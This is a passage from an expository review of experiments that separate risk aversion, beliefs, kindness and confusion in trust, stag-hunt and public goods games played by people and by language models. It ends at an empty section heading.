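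The method requires the model to combine the evidence with the same prior in every round, as a consistent Bayesian would. It also assumes that the returned share doesn't depend on the amount sent, which Yan and colleagues acknowledge may be false. The chains converged within about 20 rounds, but this doesn't show that the model used the evidence, because a model that always answered "one third" would converge immediately.

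If each answer is a random draw from the model's posterior, the chain eventually reproduces the whole prior. But the prompt asked for a prediction, and a Bayesian might answer with the posterior mean. The chain would then have the correct average but too little spread, about two thirds of the prior's standard deviation in the example above.

Yan and colleagues checked the recovered prior by using it to predict how much GPT-4.1 would return as a trustee after seeing one earlier game. The typical error was 0.119, only slightly lower than the 0.127 they got using the human distribution. Treating every share as equally likely gave an error of 0.161. The check doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 would use the same expectation when deciding how much to send.

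Describing the trustor, the player who sends the money, as a particular person changed GPT-4.1's average prediction to between 0.298 and 0.447. In a separate test with invented characters, the prediction was about 0.18 for a trustor who was neither warm nor competent, 0.20 for one who was only competent, 0.35 for one who was only warm and 0.45 for one who was both. Yan and colleagues suggest that the differences between public figures such as Malala Yousafzai and Mark Zuckerberg may reflect how much people trust them. But the descriptions applied to the trustor, so the results more directly concern how generously others would repay these people.

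### Whether models act on their stated beliefs

A model may give a sensible forecast and then not act on it. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) tested this with three models from 2024 in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* They asked each model how traits such as age, education and openness would affect the amount a person sends in the trust game, then had it play 50 characters with different traits.

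When the models predicted dollar amounts, the median correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.83 for Gemma 2 27B, 0.50 for Llama 3.1 70B and zero for Llama 3.1 8B. The models also exaggerated the importance of traits. For openness, the predicted share of variation differed from the actual share by 54 to 56 percentage points. Some of the disagreement in rankings may be noise, because dividing 50 characters into groups leaves few in each, and rankings for a trait with two levels can only agree perfectly or disagree perfectly.

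Mannekote and colleagues then included beliefs in the prompt before the models played. The table shows how closely the models' behavior followed those beliefs, where 1 means the rankings were identical.

| Beliefs in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| The model's own, slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
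| The model's own, strongly altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Both Llama models followed their own beliefs more closely after seeing them, but none of the three models reliably followed altered beliefs. A researcher who announces the odds in a prompt therefore can't assume that the model believes them. The models also had trouble predicting their own transfers to scripted partners, and their errors mostly grew as they predicted further ahead, up to six rounds.

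These beliefs were about the characters the models played, not about their partners. The Qwen3-32B copies that Kumar and colleagues trained come closer to a test, since they sent different amounts despite expecting similar returns. But they also differed in generosity.

A better test would use payoffs for which the stated belief predicts a change in behavior. In the games of Lu and colleagues, GPT-4o's estimate of about 0.64 was always above the threshold at which a selfish, risk-neutral agent would trust. If the agent received 30 for keeping its money, 35 if its trust was honored and 10 if it was betrayed, the threshold would be 0.80. A selfish, risk-neutral agent acting on an estimate of 0.64 should then keep its money. If GPT-4o still trusted, either it wasn't acting on that estimate or it had a reason to trust other than its own expected payoff.

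### What an unpaid probability means

Paying people according to a scoring rule gives them a reason to think carefully and answer honestly, but a language model doesn't receive the money. Describing the rule in a prompt might still change the model's answer, perhaps because the model imitates how people respond to such rules. More accurate answers would be useful, but they wouldn't show that the model uses the same probability when it plays.

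A researcher can test whether a model acts on its stated belief by announcing odds that match it. Suppose the model's stated belief is that 64% of partners are honest. In new conversations, the researcher offers it the same trust game, sometimes without odds and sometimes with the statement that 64% of partners are honest. Its risk attitude and concern for its partner should affect both versions equally. If it trusts much less often without the odds, it may be acting on a lower expectation than it stated, or it may dislike ambiguity. The test works only if the payoffs are set so that the announced odds affect the model's choices, since a model that always trusts would pass whatever it believed.

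The questions should also come in separate conversations. The Llama results show that a model's own forecast can influence its later play, so asking first may create the consistency the researcher hoped to measure. If the researcher asks afterward, the model may adjust its forecast to justify what it has just done. Experimenters studying people have to accept one of these risks or use different participants for each question, but a researcher can give the same model the game alone, the question alone, and both together in each order, and see how much the order changes the answers.

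## Coordination games and dilemmas, where caution looks like unwillingness to cooperate

Expectations matter most when cooperating is worthwhile only if others cooperate too. An agent may want everyone to cooperate and still hold back because it isn't confident enough that the others will. To an observer, this caution looks the same as unwillingness to cooperate.

### The stag hunt

In a stag hunt, each player chooses to hunt either a stag, which takes everyone's help, or a hare, which anyone can catch alone. The stag is worth more, but a player who hunts it without enough help gets little or nothing. A player who expects the others to hunt the stag does best by joining them, and so has no reason to let them down.

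The game has two equilibria, combinations of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Everyone hunts the stag in one and hares in the other. The stag equilibrium is **payoff-dominant**, meaning it gives everyone a higher payoff. The hare equilibrium is often **risk-dominant**, meaning it is safer when players are unsure what the others will do. With two players, hare is risk-dominant if a risk-neutral player needs more than a 50% chance of the partner's help before hunting the stag.

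Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, had ten copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, play a demanding version for 20 rounds. Stag paid 20 if all ten agents chose it and 0 otherwise, while hare always paid 12. Suppose an agent believes that each of the nine others will join with probability *q*, independently of the rest. All nine then join with probability *q*⁹, and a selfish, risk-neutral agent should hunt the stag if

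20*q*⁹ ≥ 12, which gives *q* ≥ 0.945.

If the agent values a payoff at its square root (*r* = 0.5), the condition becomes √20 × *q*⁹ ≥ √12. The table compares these thresholds with those for a single partner and the same payoffs.

| Risk attitude | Nine others must join | One partner must join |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.945 | 0.60 |
| Square-root utility | 0.972 | 0.77 |

If an agent expects each of the nine others to cooperate 90% of the time, the chance that all nine join is 39%. Hunting the stag is then worth 7.7 on average, so the agent should hunt hares.

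Kindness lowers the threshold but does not remove it. Suppose a risk-neutral agent values each point another player gets at a tenth of one of its own. Its choice affects the others only when all nine of them hunt the stag. Joining them then gives each of them 20 points instead of nothing, so the agent hunts the stag if (20 + 18)*q*⁹ ≥ 12, or *q* ≥ 0.88. If this agent estimates *q* at 0.85, it hunts hares, while a selfish agent that estimates *q* at 0.95 hunts the stag. The rate of cooperation in this game is therefore not enough to establish whether agents are kind or ill-willed.

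The calculation treats the nine decisions as independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. If an agent were sure the other nine would all make the same choice, it would need only a 0.60 chance that they would join.

In the experiment, the Qwen agents settled on the stag almost regardless of how much they could see of each other's past choices. They may have been very confident in each other, or they may have hunted the stag by default. Raising the payoff for hare from 12 to 19 would help distinguish these explanations, because a risk-neutral agent would then hunt the stag only if its confidence in the others exceeded 0.994.

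### Fear and greed in the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma adds a reason to defect that the stag hunt lacks, which is greed. Its payoffs are *T* for defecting against a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating with a defector. **Fear** is *P* − *S*, the amount a player loses by cooperating with a defector. **Greed** is *T* − *R*, the amount a player gains by defecting against a cooperator.

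With the payoffs from the earlier example (90, 65, 25 and 10), fear is 15 points and greed is 25. In a two-player stag hunt with payoffs of 20, 12 and 0, fear is 12 and greed is −8, so fear is the only reason for a selfish player not to cooperate.

A selfish, risk-neutral agent should cooperate if

*q*(*R* − *T*) ≥ (1 − *q*)(*P* − *S*).

In a prisoner's dilemma the left side is never positive, so no belief about the partner is optimistic enough to make a selfish agent cooperate. But some agents dislike exploiting a cooperator. If that feels like losing 35 points, the 90 points from defecting on a cooperator are worth only 55, less than the 65 from mutual cooperation. The dilemma is then a stag hunt for this agent, and it cooperates if *q* is at least 0.60. Below that, it defects just as a selfish agent would.

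Changing one payoff at a time can distinguish the two. Raising *S* to the level of *P* removes fear, and lowering *T* to *R* or below removes greed. The table compares a selfish agent that expects cooperation with probability 0.7 to a reluctant exploiter that has the 35-point cost and expects cooperation with probability 0.2.

| Payoffs | Fear | Greed | Selfish optimist | Reluctant exploiter, pessimistic |
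|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 25 | Defects | Defects |
| *S* raised from 10 to 25 | 0 | 25 | Defects | Cooperates |
| *T* lowered from 90 to 50 | 15 | −15 | Cooperates | Defects |

This works only if the agent's expectations stay the same, and the 2020 experiments on one-shot dilemmas showed that new payoffs can change them. A researcher can prevent this change by using a program as the partner and telling the agent how often it cooperates.

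### Pricing a coordination game against a lottery

Strategic uncertainty is a player's uncertainty about what other players will choose. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels measured it in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games* (2009) by having people put a price on a coordination game and on a lottery. The figures below come from the 2004 working paper version. Its participants were 174 people at universities in Frankfurt and Barcelona, and 86 at a meeting in Cologne, most of them members of the high-IQ society Mensa.

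Each participant chose 40 times between a sure payment, which ranged from €1.50 to €15, and an option that paid €15 or nothing. In ten of these choices, the €15 came from a lottery with a 2/3 chance of winning. In the other 30, it came only if enough members of the participant's group also chose the uncertain option. The highest sure payment that a person turned down is roughly their price for that option. These are the average prices in the Frankfurt groups of ten:

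| What the €15 depends on | Average price |
|---|---|
| A lottery with a 2/3 chance | €7.50 |
| At least 4 of the 10 joining | €9.40 |
| At least 7 of the 10 joining | €6.50 |
| All 10 joining | €4.00 |

So the same people seem trusting or distrustful depending on how many others they need to join them. When all ten had to join and the sure payment was €9, the ratio of sure to uncertain payoff was the same as in Ilami and Heydari's stag hunt. Heinemann and colleagues calculated from people's choices that groups in Frankfurt and Cologne had practically no chance of success. The Qwen agents did much better, but they had 20 rounds to coordinate, while the human participants had one.

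Cautious people also cooperated less. In Frankfurt, people who priced the lottery €1 higher priced the coordination games about 55 cents higher. This link is clearer than most studies of trust have found. Some of the link may come from the shared list format, since a person who tends to switch near the middle of a list would do so on every list.

With both prices, a researcher can separate caution from pessimism. Suppose someone values the lottery at €7.50, which implies *r* = 0.415, and values a coordination game at €4.50. Given that risk attitude, they must believe the group's chance of success is (4.50/15)^0.585, or about 0.49. A researcher who assumed risk neutrality would infer a chance of 0.30 and mistake the person's caution for pessimism about the group.

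Using calculations of this kind, Heinemann and colleagues found that 70% of the Frankfurt participants overestimated the chance of success when success required everyone to join, and only 14% underestimated it. Undue pessimism therefore does not explain their reluctance in those games, and if anything they were too willing to join.

The study also tested a simple rule for someone who has no idea what the others will do. If every possible share of cooperators is equally likely, a risk-neutral player should join when the sure payment is below

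€15 × (1 − (*K* − 1)/*N*),

where *K* of the *N* players must join. When all ten must join, this is only €1.50. In Frankfurt, 78% of participants would have done better by following this rule than they did with their own choices, as would 88% in Cologne. Applied to the ten-agent stag hunt, the rule recommends the stag only if hare pays less than 2.

The inferred probability of 0.49 still combines the person's belief with any dislike of depending on others. The sure payment is also part of the game, so raising it makes other people less likely to join. *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes* (Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by keeping the game fixed. Participants in Berlin played a two-player stag hunt in which a risk-neutral player again needs a 0.60 chance that the partner will cooperate. They estimated how many of ten other participants would cooperate, and named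 the payment they would accept instead of playing. They also priced lotteries with the same payoffs, some with known odds and some with unknown.

The median participant gave the better outcome less weight than their own estimate of what the partner would do justified. They treated lotteries with unknown odds in much the same way, and did not dislike depending on a partner in itself. People may therefore hold back in a stag hunt more because they don't know the odds than because the outcome depends on another person. In a game that rewarded players for choosing differently from each other, the median participant instead gave the better outcome too much weight, so this pessimism is not a fixed trait.

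### Contributions that depend on what others give

Another method removes the uncertainty about other players. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr introduced it in 2001 for public goods games, and *Conditional cooperation and betrayal aversion* (Cubitt, Gächter and Quercia, 2017) used it in three studies. Four players each have 20 tokens. A token is worth 1 point to a player who keeps it, while a contributed token gives each of the four players 0.4 points. Contributing a token therefore leaves the contributor 0.6 points worse off and gives the other three 1.2 points in total.

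Each player makes an ordinary contribution without knowing what the others will give. They also fill in a table with how much they would give for each whole-number average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. The experimenters use the table of one randomly chosen player and the ordinary contributions of the other three, so everyone has a reason to take both tasks seriously.

Each row of the table fixes what the others give, so the player's answers don't depend on their beliefs or risk attitude. In the laboratory study by Cubitt and colleagues, 60% of the players analyzed were conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more. Another 26% were free riders, who entered zero in every row.

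Simple kindness can't explain why conditional cooperators contribute more when others do. A player who values each point others earn at a fixed fraction of a point of their own should contribute everything if that fraction is at least one half and nothing if it is lower, whatever the others do. Conditional cooperators must have some other motive, such as reciprocity, conformity or a dislike of earning less than the rest of the group.

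Comparing a player's table with their ordinary contribution can reveal caution. Suppose a player would give 10 tokens if the others gave 10, and expects them to give 10, but contributes only 4 when their choices are unknown. This player is willing to cooperate, and probably holds back 6 tokens to avoid the risk of giving more than the others.

Cubitt and colleagues suspected that conditional cooperators hold back because they are betrayal-averse. They measured betrayal aversion in the usual way, by comparing the minimum acceptable probability in a trust game with that in a risky dictator game. The average gap between the two games was 0.06 for conditional cooperators and 0.07 for free riders, so they found no special link between betrayal aversion and conditional cooperation.

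They then asked people online to choose between two imaginary taxis. One charged a fixed $12. The other charged $8 four times out of five. The rest of the time it charged $16, either because bad weather slowed the ride or because the driver took a detour to make more money. The table shows how many people chose the fixed fare.

| | Bad weather, 359 people | Dishonest driver, 359 people | Bad weather, 600 people | Dishonest driver, 600 people |
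|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 47% | 63% | 46% | 60% |
| Free riders | 24% | 50% | 36% | 31% |
| Others | 50% | 80% | 77% | 72% |

Cubitt and colleagues see strong evidence that conditional cooperation and betrayal aversion are linked. The results show that conditional cooperators avoid dishonest drivers more than bad weather, but not that they differ from free riders in this. In the smaller study, the gap in avoidance was 26 percentage points for the 31 free riders and 16 for conditional cooperators. In the larger study, the gap was 19 points greater for conditional cooperators, with a standard error of about 11.

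The laboratory study's result about conditional cooperators is more relevant to caution. Among those whose ordinary contribution was zero, the betrayal-aversion gap was 0.14, and it shrank by about 0.009 for each token contributed. Some people who would match others' contributions may therefore give nothing when they can't see what others give, because they fear exploitation. The taxi studies did not clearly reproduce this pattern.

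Language models can fill in the same table, with a new conversation for each row. Their behavior in groups suggests that many of their schedules would rise with the contributions of others. In Ilami and Heydari's public goods game, the Qwen agents tended to move their contributions toward those they had observed. This mostly spread low contributions, and the group earned the most when agents saw no individual contributions. Either reciprocity or imitation could explain why the agents followed what they saw. Showing an agent the contributions of a separate group, whose choices don't affect its payoff, would help to distinguish the two explanations, because only an imitator should follow that group.

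### Learning agents with an adjustable risk attitude

Researchers can set an artificial agent's risk attitude directly and see whether it alone changes cooperation. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) did this with pairs of agents that learned a stag hunt by trial and error. The agents, which were small learning programs rather than language models, moved around a grid, picked up either stag or hare, and then met to collect their payoffs. Each got 4 if both carried stag and 2 if both carried hare. If only one carried stag, that agent got 0 and the other got 2.

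In the paper's formal definition, a higher value of the risk parameter, τ, means more risk aversion, but its account of the experiments treats agents with low τ as the cautious ones. The cautious agents (τ of 0.05 or less) settled on hare and earned about 20 points per episode as a team, while the less cautious agents (τ of 0.5 or more) settled on stag and earned about 60.

A risk-neutral agent with these payoffs needs exactly a 50% chance that its partner will bring a stag. Neither equilibrium is therefore safer than the other, and slight risk aversion is enough to favor hare. Under the exponential form of risk aversion that the paper defines, the threshold is

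*q* ≥ 1/(1 + e^(−2*t*)),

where a higher *t* means more caution. It rises from 0.50 at *t* = 0 to 0.73 at *t* = 0.5 and 0.88 at *t* = 1.

None of these agents gave any weight to its partner's payoff, so concern for the partner can't explain why some pairs hunted stags and others hunted hares. This is direct evidence that risk attitude alone can determine whether cooperation is high or low. However, it comes from a single training run per setting, and the hares were closer to the agents' starting positions, which made them easier to collect as well as safer.

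Risk attitude also shapes what agents learn to expect. A cautious agent hunts stag less often, so its partner learns that hunting stag usually fails and switches to hare. By the end of training, even a risk-neutral agent would do best to hunt hare with that partner. A researcher who tested only the trained agents might attribute the outcome to pessimistic beliefs and miss that caution had produced them.

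Caution had an advantage when Gonzales and colleagues made the partner act erratically. The hare hunters kept most of their earlier return, while the stag hunters' return fell sharply. But the stag hunters started from a much higher return, so they could lose a larger share and still earn more. For example, a pair that loses half of its 60 points still has 30, which is more than a pair that keeps all of its 20.

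### Caution for oneself and for someone else

An AI agent often takes risks with other people's money. If it declines a joint project on a user's behalf, it may be protecting the user, even if it would accept the same risk for itself. In *The Role of Responsibility in AI's Strategic Risk-Taking*, DeAngelo, McCannon and Wyatt (2026) tested for this difference in GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 OpenAI model. They repeated an experiment that Charness and Jackson (2009) ran with human participants, in which stag paid 9 if both sides chose it and 1 otherwise, and hare always paid 8. A risk-neutral player would choose stag only if the other side had at least a 7/8 chance of choosing it too.

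In one condition, each player decided only for itself. In the other, each decided for itself and a silent teammate, who received the same payoff. An agent with constant relative risk aversion that values its teammate's points as much as its own should have the same threshold in both conditions, because counting the teammate's points doubles every payoff.

| Who chose | Stag when playing for oneself | Stag when playing for a pair |
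|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 76% |

GPT-4o-mini took more risks when someone else's payoff was at stake, whereas people took fewer. The two copies of the model nearly always settled on the same option and stayed with it, so the 15,000 choices in each condition amount to only about 500 independent sessions. Even so, the 15-point difference is far too large to be due to chance.

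The effect of responsibility could still come from beliefs, because the opponent was also deciding for a pair and GPT-4o-mini may have expected a responsible opponent to choose stag more often. To check how the model responded to its opponent, DeAngelo and colleagues replaced the opponent with a random program that behaved the same way in both conditions. When the program chose stag half the time, GPT-4o-mini chose it 36% of the time for itself and 38% for a pair. When the program chose stag 7/8 of the time, the figures were 74% and 88%. This 14-point gap suggests that responsibility affected more than the model's view of its opponent. But the model had to learn over 15 rounds how often the program chose stag, so its early expectations could still have differed between conditions.

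The effect also depended heavily on the prompt. When the options were labeled "Option-A" and "Option-B" instead of stag and hare, GPT-4o-mini chose the cooperative one only 1% of the time for itself and 3% of the time for a pair. Giving the model a persona usually reversed the effect of responsibility. The experiment therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini is generally bolder on other people's behalf.

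The pair condition also leaves the agent's own payoff at stake, which mixes the two kinds of caution. A better test would give the agent a fixed payment and let its choice affect only the user. If the prompt also stated the probability that the other side would choose stag, the researcher could find the lowest probability at which the model chooses stag, first for itself and then for the user. With payoffs of 9, 8 and 1, a model that chooses stag from about 0.95 for itself and only from about 0.98 for the user acts as if *r* were 1 for itself and 2 for the user. At a probability of 0.96, it would cooperate for itself and decline for the user, even though it has the same expectation of its partner in both cases.

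## Testing for habits and mistakes that no motive explains

Most people who fill in the contribution tables described above give more if the others give more, and economists usually explain this by a motive such as reciprocity. But most people fill in the table in much the same way when the other players are computers, which have no use for money, so some apparent motives may be habits or mistakes about how the game works.

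To detect such habits and mistakes, a researcher can offer an agent a cooperative act that costs it money and helps nobody. Contributing to an ordinary public good is a **dominated action**, meaning that it lowers the agent's own payoff whatever the others do, but a kind agent still has a reason to contribute because the other players gain. The researcher therefore has to remove that gain. If the agent still contributes, neither caution nor its expectations of the others can be the reason, since contributing leaves it with less money whatever happens. Concern for the others' payoffs can't be the reason either, since they gain nothing.

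### Confusion in public goods games

Andreoni (1995), in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, tried to measure how much human cooperation comes from confusion about the payoffs. Students played ten rounds in groups of five, and the groups changed every round. Each student had 60 tokens per round. A student earned one cent for each token they kept, while each token they contributed paid half a cent to every member of the group, including them.

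Forty students received their earnings in the usual way. Another 40 received cash according to their rank in the group, from 95 cents for the highest earner to 65 cents for the lowest. These payments fixed the group's total, so contributing only moved a student down the ranking. A third set of 40 saw their rank but received their earnings in the usual way, to test whether the information alone changed behavior.

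The students gave 44% of their tokens under the usual rules, 23% when they also saw their rank, and 13% when rank determined their pay. Andreoni counted how many students gave anything at all, and attributed at least 33% of cooperative choices to confusion and at least 43% to kindness. The rest disappeared when students saw their rank but were paid as usual, and could have come from either confusion or kindness. Confusion accounted for 81% of cooperation in the first round and 14% in the last.

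Students paid by rank still have some reason to be kind, because dropping in the ranking leaves more money for someone else. One student began contributing everything halfway through to "give others a chance", which the method counts as confusion.

Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether people contribute even when no one else benefits. Twenty students played in groups of four, and 32 others each played with three computers. The experimenters had fixed the computers' contributions in advance, and the students playing with computers saw the total of those contributions before deciding. Students gave 53% of their tokens in human groups and 29% with computers, which suggests that confusion produced 54% of the contributions in human groups.

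Over ten rounds, giving fell from 46% to 14% among students playing with computers, but only from 62% to 51% among those playing with people. Houser and Kurzban conclude that people cooperate less over time because they come to understand the game. Andreoni had attributed much of the decline in later rounds to kind players being disappointed by others. There were only five human groups, and the decline in their giving was only borderline significant. Houser and Kurzban acknowledge that the students playing with computers may also have wanted to save the experimenter money or avoid looking greedy.

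*Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) applied the same idea to the contribution table. The 72 participants divided into the usual types even when playing with computers. About half were conditional cooperators, according to the later paper *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*. Participants who misunderstood how to maximize their income cooperated more, and the standard control questions did not guarantee understanding.

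A much larger experiment in Lausanne confirmed the pattern. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, had 845 people fill in the table twice, once for a group of people and once for three computers that contributed random amounts. Participants had to click a button confirming that they were in a group "with the computer only", yet 83% gave the computers something. Conditional cooperators made up 76% of participants when the others were people and 69% when they were computers. Only 7% cooperated conditionally with people and gave the computers nothing, the pattern expected of someone who cares about fairness between people.

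| Experiment | Given under the usual rules | Given when it couldn't help the group | Share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreoni, pay by rank | 44% | 13% | 28% |
| Houser and Kurzban, computer partners | 53% | 29% | 54% |
| Lausanne, computer partners | 34% | 30% | 89% |

Experience probably explains part of the difference between the last two rows. The Lausanne participants made each decision once, while Houser and Kurzban averaged over ten rounds. In the first of those ten rounds, the share that remained was already 74%.

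Many people apparently take the public goods game for something like a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the others. This would explain why they contribute more when a computer does. They might also be so used to cooperating that they do it even with machines, or they might not believe that they are playing with machines. The Lausanne researchers reply that these explanations would make the results with human partners just as hard to interpret.

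Researchers disagree about whether better instructions remove the confusion. Wang and coauthors (2024) let people play only after they had answered every quiz question correctly. They reported that at most 4% then misunderstood the game, and concluded that confusion can't explain cooperation. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out that 74% of the participants in one of those experiments still failed another question, which asked whether the contribution that earns a player the most depends on what the others give. It doesn't. In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) add that the experiments had no comparison group with the usual shorter quiz, so they can't show that the longer quiz reduced confusion.

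Confusion explains only part of why people contribute. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012) found that simple learning can't reproduce how contributions change over time in ordinary games. But a researcher who treats every contribution as a sign of kindness will overestimate kindness, perhaps by a lot.

### Paying when there is no risk

The collective-risk game that Huynh and colleagues ran with language models allows a simple test. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120 units, they lose their remaining savings with probability *p*. When *p* is zero, contributing reduces a player's own savings and benefits no one.

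The study covered 3,950 games with five models. The zero-risk games used three prompts. The original prompt described the pool as a "climate account" and the target as one the group "must" reach, but didn't specify what players should aim for. A neutral version removed the loaded words. The third kept the neutral wording and added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The table shows the average total each player paid, out of 40. Each figure comes from ten games among six copies of the model.

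| Model | No risk, original | No risk, neutral | No risk, own payoff only | 10% risk, own payoff only | 90% risk, own payoff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

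With the original prompt, four of the five models paid about as much to prevent an impossible disaster as to prevent a real one. Removing the loaded words made little difference. Adding the sentence about the player's own payoff nearly eliminated the payments of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so neither model pays out of a fixed habit. Both can recognize a useless payment, at least when the prompt tells them to care about money.

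The zero-risk test rules out motives that depend on how much money people end up with, but other motives remain. An agent might follow a norm of paying its share, or enjoy giving for its own sake, which economists call warm glow. It might also have assumed that its task was to reach the target, because that was the only aim in the prompt. In each case, the agent could stop paying when told that only its own cash matters.

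Huynh and colleagues note that they had no version in which the group's payoff was the goal. Such a version would help, because at zero risk the group also does best if nobody contributes. Given that goal, an agent that had contributed only because it was unsure of its goal should stop. One that kept contributing would be treating contributions as good in themselves, or would have misunderstood the game.

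Grok 4.20's behavior is harder to explain by any motive. All 60 of its players paid something at zero risk, even after the prompt said that only their own cash mattered, and on average they gave up more than nine tenths of their money. This looks like a habit or a failure to understand, but it may not be a fixed trait of the model. At 10% and 90% risk, rewording the original prompt in one way, without changing the rules, cut Grok's average payment from 35.1 units to 20.6. The researchers did not try that rewording at zero risk.

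GPT-5.6 Luna did the opposite and paid nothing at zero risk. But with the original prompt, it paid about 20 units at every positive level of risk, so it may have been following a rule like "pay your share if there is any danger" rather than considering how large the risk was. It paid less at low risk than at high risk only when the prompt said that its own payoff was all that mattered.

Huynh and colleagues also cite a test of the same kind, a 2025 study by Jen-tse Huang and coauthors in which models' contributions to a public good could stay the same even when the good returned nothing.

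### How much caution can explain

Above zero risk, flat contributions are much weaker evidence of a habit. Consider a player with logarithmic utility (*r* = 1) that can pay 20 units and be sure of reaching the target, or pay nothing and miss it. Paying leaves 20 units for certain, which is worth ln 20, or about 3.0. Paying nothing is worth

(1 − *p*) ln 40 + *p* ln 0.

Because ln 0 is minus infinity, the whole expression is minus infinity for any *p* above zero, so the player pays its share at a risk of 1% just as it does at 90%. At zero risk the second term disappears, and the player keeps its 40 units because ln 40, about 3.7, is greater than ln 20. Any player that prefers more money to less would also choose a certain 40 units over a certain 20.

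Somewhat weaker caution is enough at most risk levels. Huynh and colleagues calculate that a player prefers to pay if

*r* ≥ 1 − log₂(1/(1 − *p*)),

which is 0.85 at a risk of 10%. That is still more caution than six safe choices on Holt and Laury's list imply.

The logarithmic example also depends on the player having no other money. If the player counts one unit of its own that would be safe from the disaster, it compares ln 21 with (1 − *p*) ln 41 + *p* ln 1, and pays only if the risk is above 18%. With ten such units, it pays only above 32%. A language model has no money, and nobody knows which of these calculations, if any, suits it.

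Kindness explains even less at low risk. If five players each pay 20 units and the sixth pays nothing, the group misses the target. At a 10% risk, paying nothing raises the sixth player's average payoff from 20 to 36 and lowers each of the others' from 20 to 18. The player gains 16 units and the others lose 10 in total, so a risk-neutral player would pay only if it valued their money at least 1.6 times as much as its own. At a 30% risk, valuing their money 0.27 times as much as its own is enough.

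Making the disaster destroy half of everyone's savings instead of all of them would test the caution explanation. A player that paid nothing would then end with either 40 or 20 units, while one that paid its share would end with at most 20, so even an extremely cautious player would have no selfish reason to pay. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite would be the most interesting models to test because, when told that only their own payoff mattered, they paid almost nothing at zero risk and a full share at 10%, as the logarithmic player would. If they still paid a full share in the new game under the same instruction, caution could not be the reason.

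### Paying after the outcome is certain

Contributions can also become useless partway through the game. To create such cases, Huynh and colleagues placed each model in a group with five scripted players. If these players always give 4 units, they add 20 per round, so the pool reaches 120 by the end of round 6 even if the model gives nothing. If they always give nothing, the target is out of reach from the start, and by round 6 or 7 it is clear from the history that even maximum contributions from all six players in the remaining rounds would fall short. The model doesn't know that its partners are scripted, so it may reasonably contribute at first to see how they respond, but no belief about them can justify contributing once the outcome is certain.

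The table shows the average amounts paid before and after that point. Each pair of figures comes from 50 games at risks from 10% to 90%.

| Model | Partners give 4: before | Partners give 4: after | Partners give 0: before | Partners give 0: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.2 | 1.1 | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 10.9 | 0.0 | 13.6 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5 | 0.0 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
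| Qwen3-235B | 12.3 | 8.1 | 17.8 | 12.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.7 | 16.2 | 19.6 | 11.1 |

The first three models stopped paying almost completely, although two of them had paid at zero risk with the same prompt. They evidently respond to whether the group still needs money, even if they don't adjust to the size of the risk. Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept paying. With generous partners, Grok paid nearly the maximum allowed in the remaining rounds.

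Arithmetic errors may account for some of this waste. The prompt lists every past contribution but not the running total, so a model has to add up as many as 54 numbers before the last round. Claude Haiku 4.5 can usually keep track of the total. Among copies of itself, it paid nothing in the last round 89% of the time if the pool had already reached 120, and only 12% of the time if it hadn't. Printing the total in the prompt would show whether Qwen and Grok also stop paying once the pool reaches 120. Arithmetic errors can't explain Grok's payments at zero risk, though, because it takes no addition to see that a disaster with a 0% chance won't happen.

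Grok's choices with scripted partners look much more like a habit than a calculation. Before it could know anything about its partners, it opened with 4 units in 103 of its 200 scripted games and with 2 in the rest. With partners who always gave 2, it gave an average of 39.1 units in total after opening with 4, and exactly 20 after opening with 2. Across all its scripted games, the first move accounted for 74% of the variation in its total, compared with 2% for the type of partner and 1% for the risk. Grok may be copying its own earlier moves, which the prompt shows it each round.

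The other four models responded to their partners but hardly at all to the risk. With partners who always gave 0, 2 or 4, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in how much these models gave. Risk, alone or in combination with the partner, explained at most 5%, compared with 50% for an agent that always made the most profitable choice. No model kept its whole endowment in any of the 1,000 scripted games, though this was the most profitable choice in more than half of them.

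A habit can also look like selfishness. When Qwen3-235B played with five players who always gave 2 units, it skipped its last payment as usual, and the group missed the target by exactly 2 units in 47 of 50 games. At a 90% risk, skipping that payment meant a 10% chance of keeping 22 units instead of a certain 20, a choice that neither greed nor caution explains. It also had little reason to expect the group to fail regardless, because its partners had never missed a payment.

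### Correct answers and unchanged play

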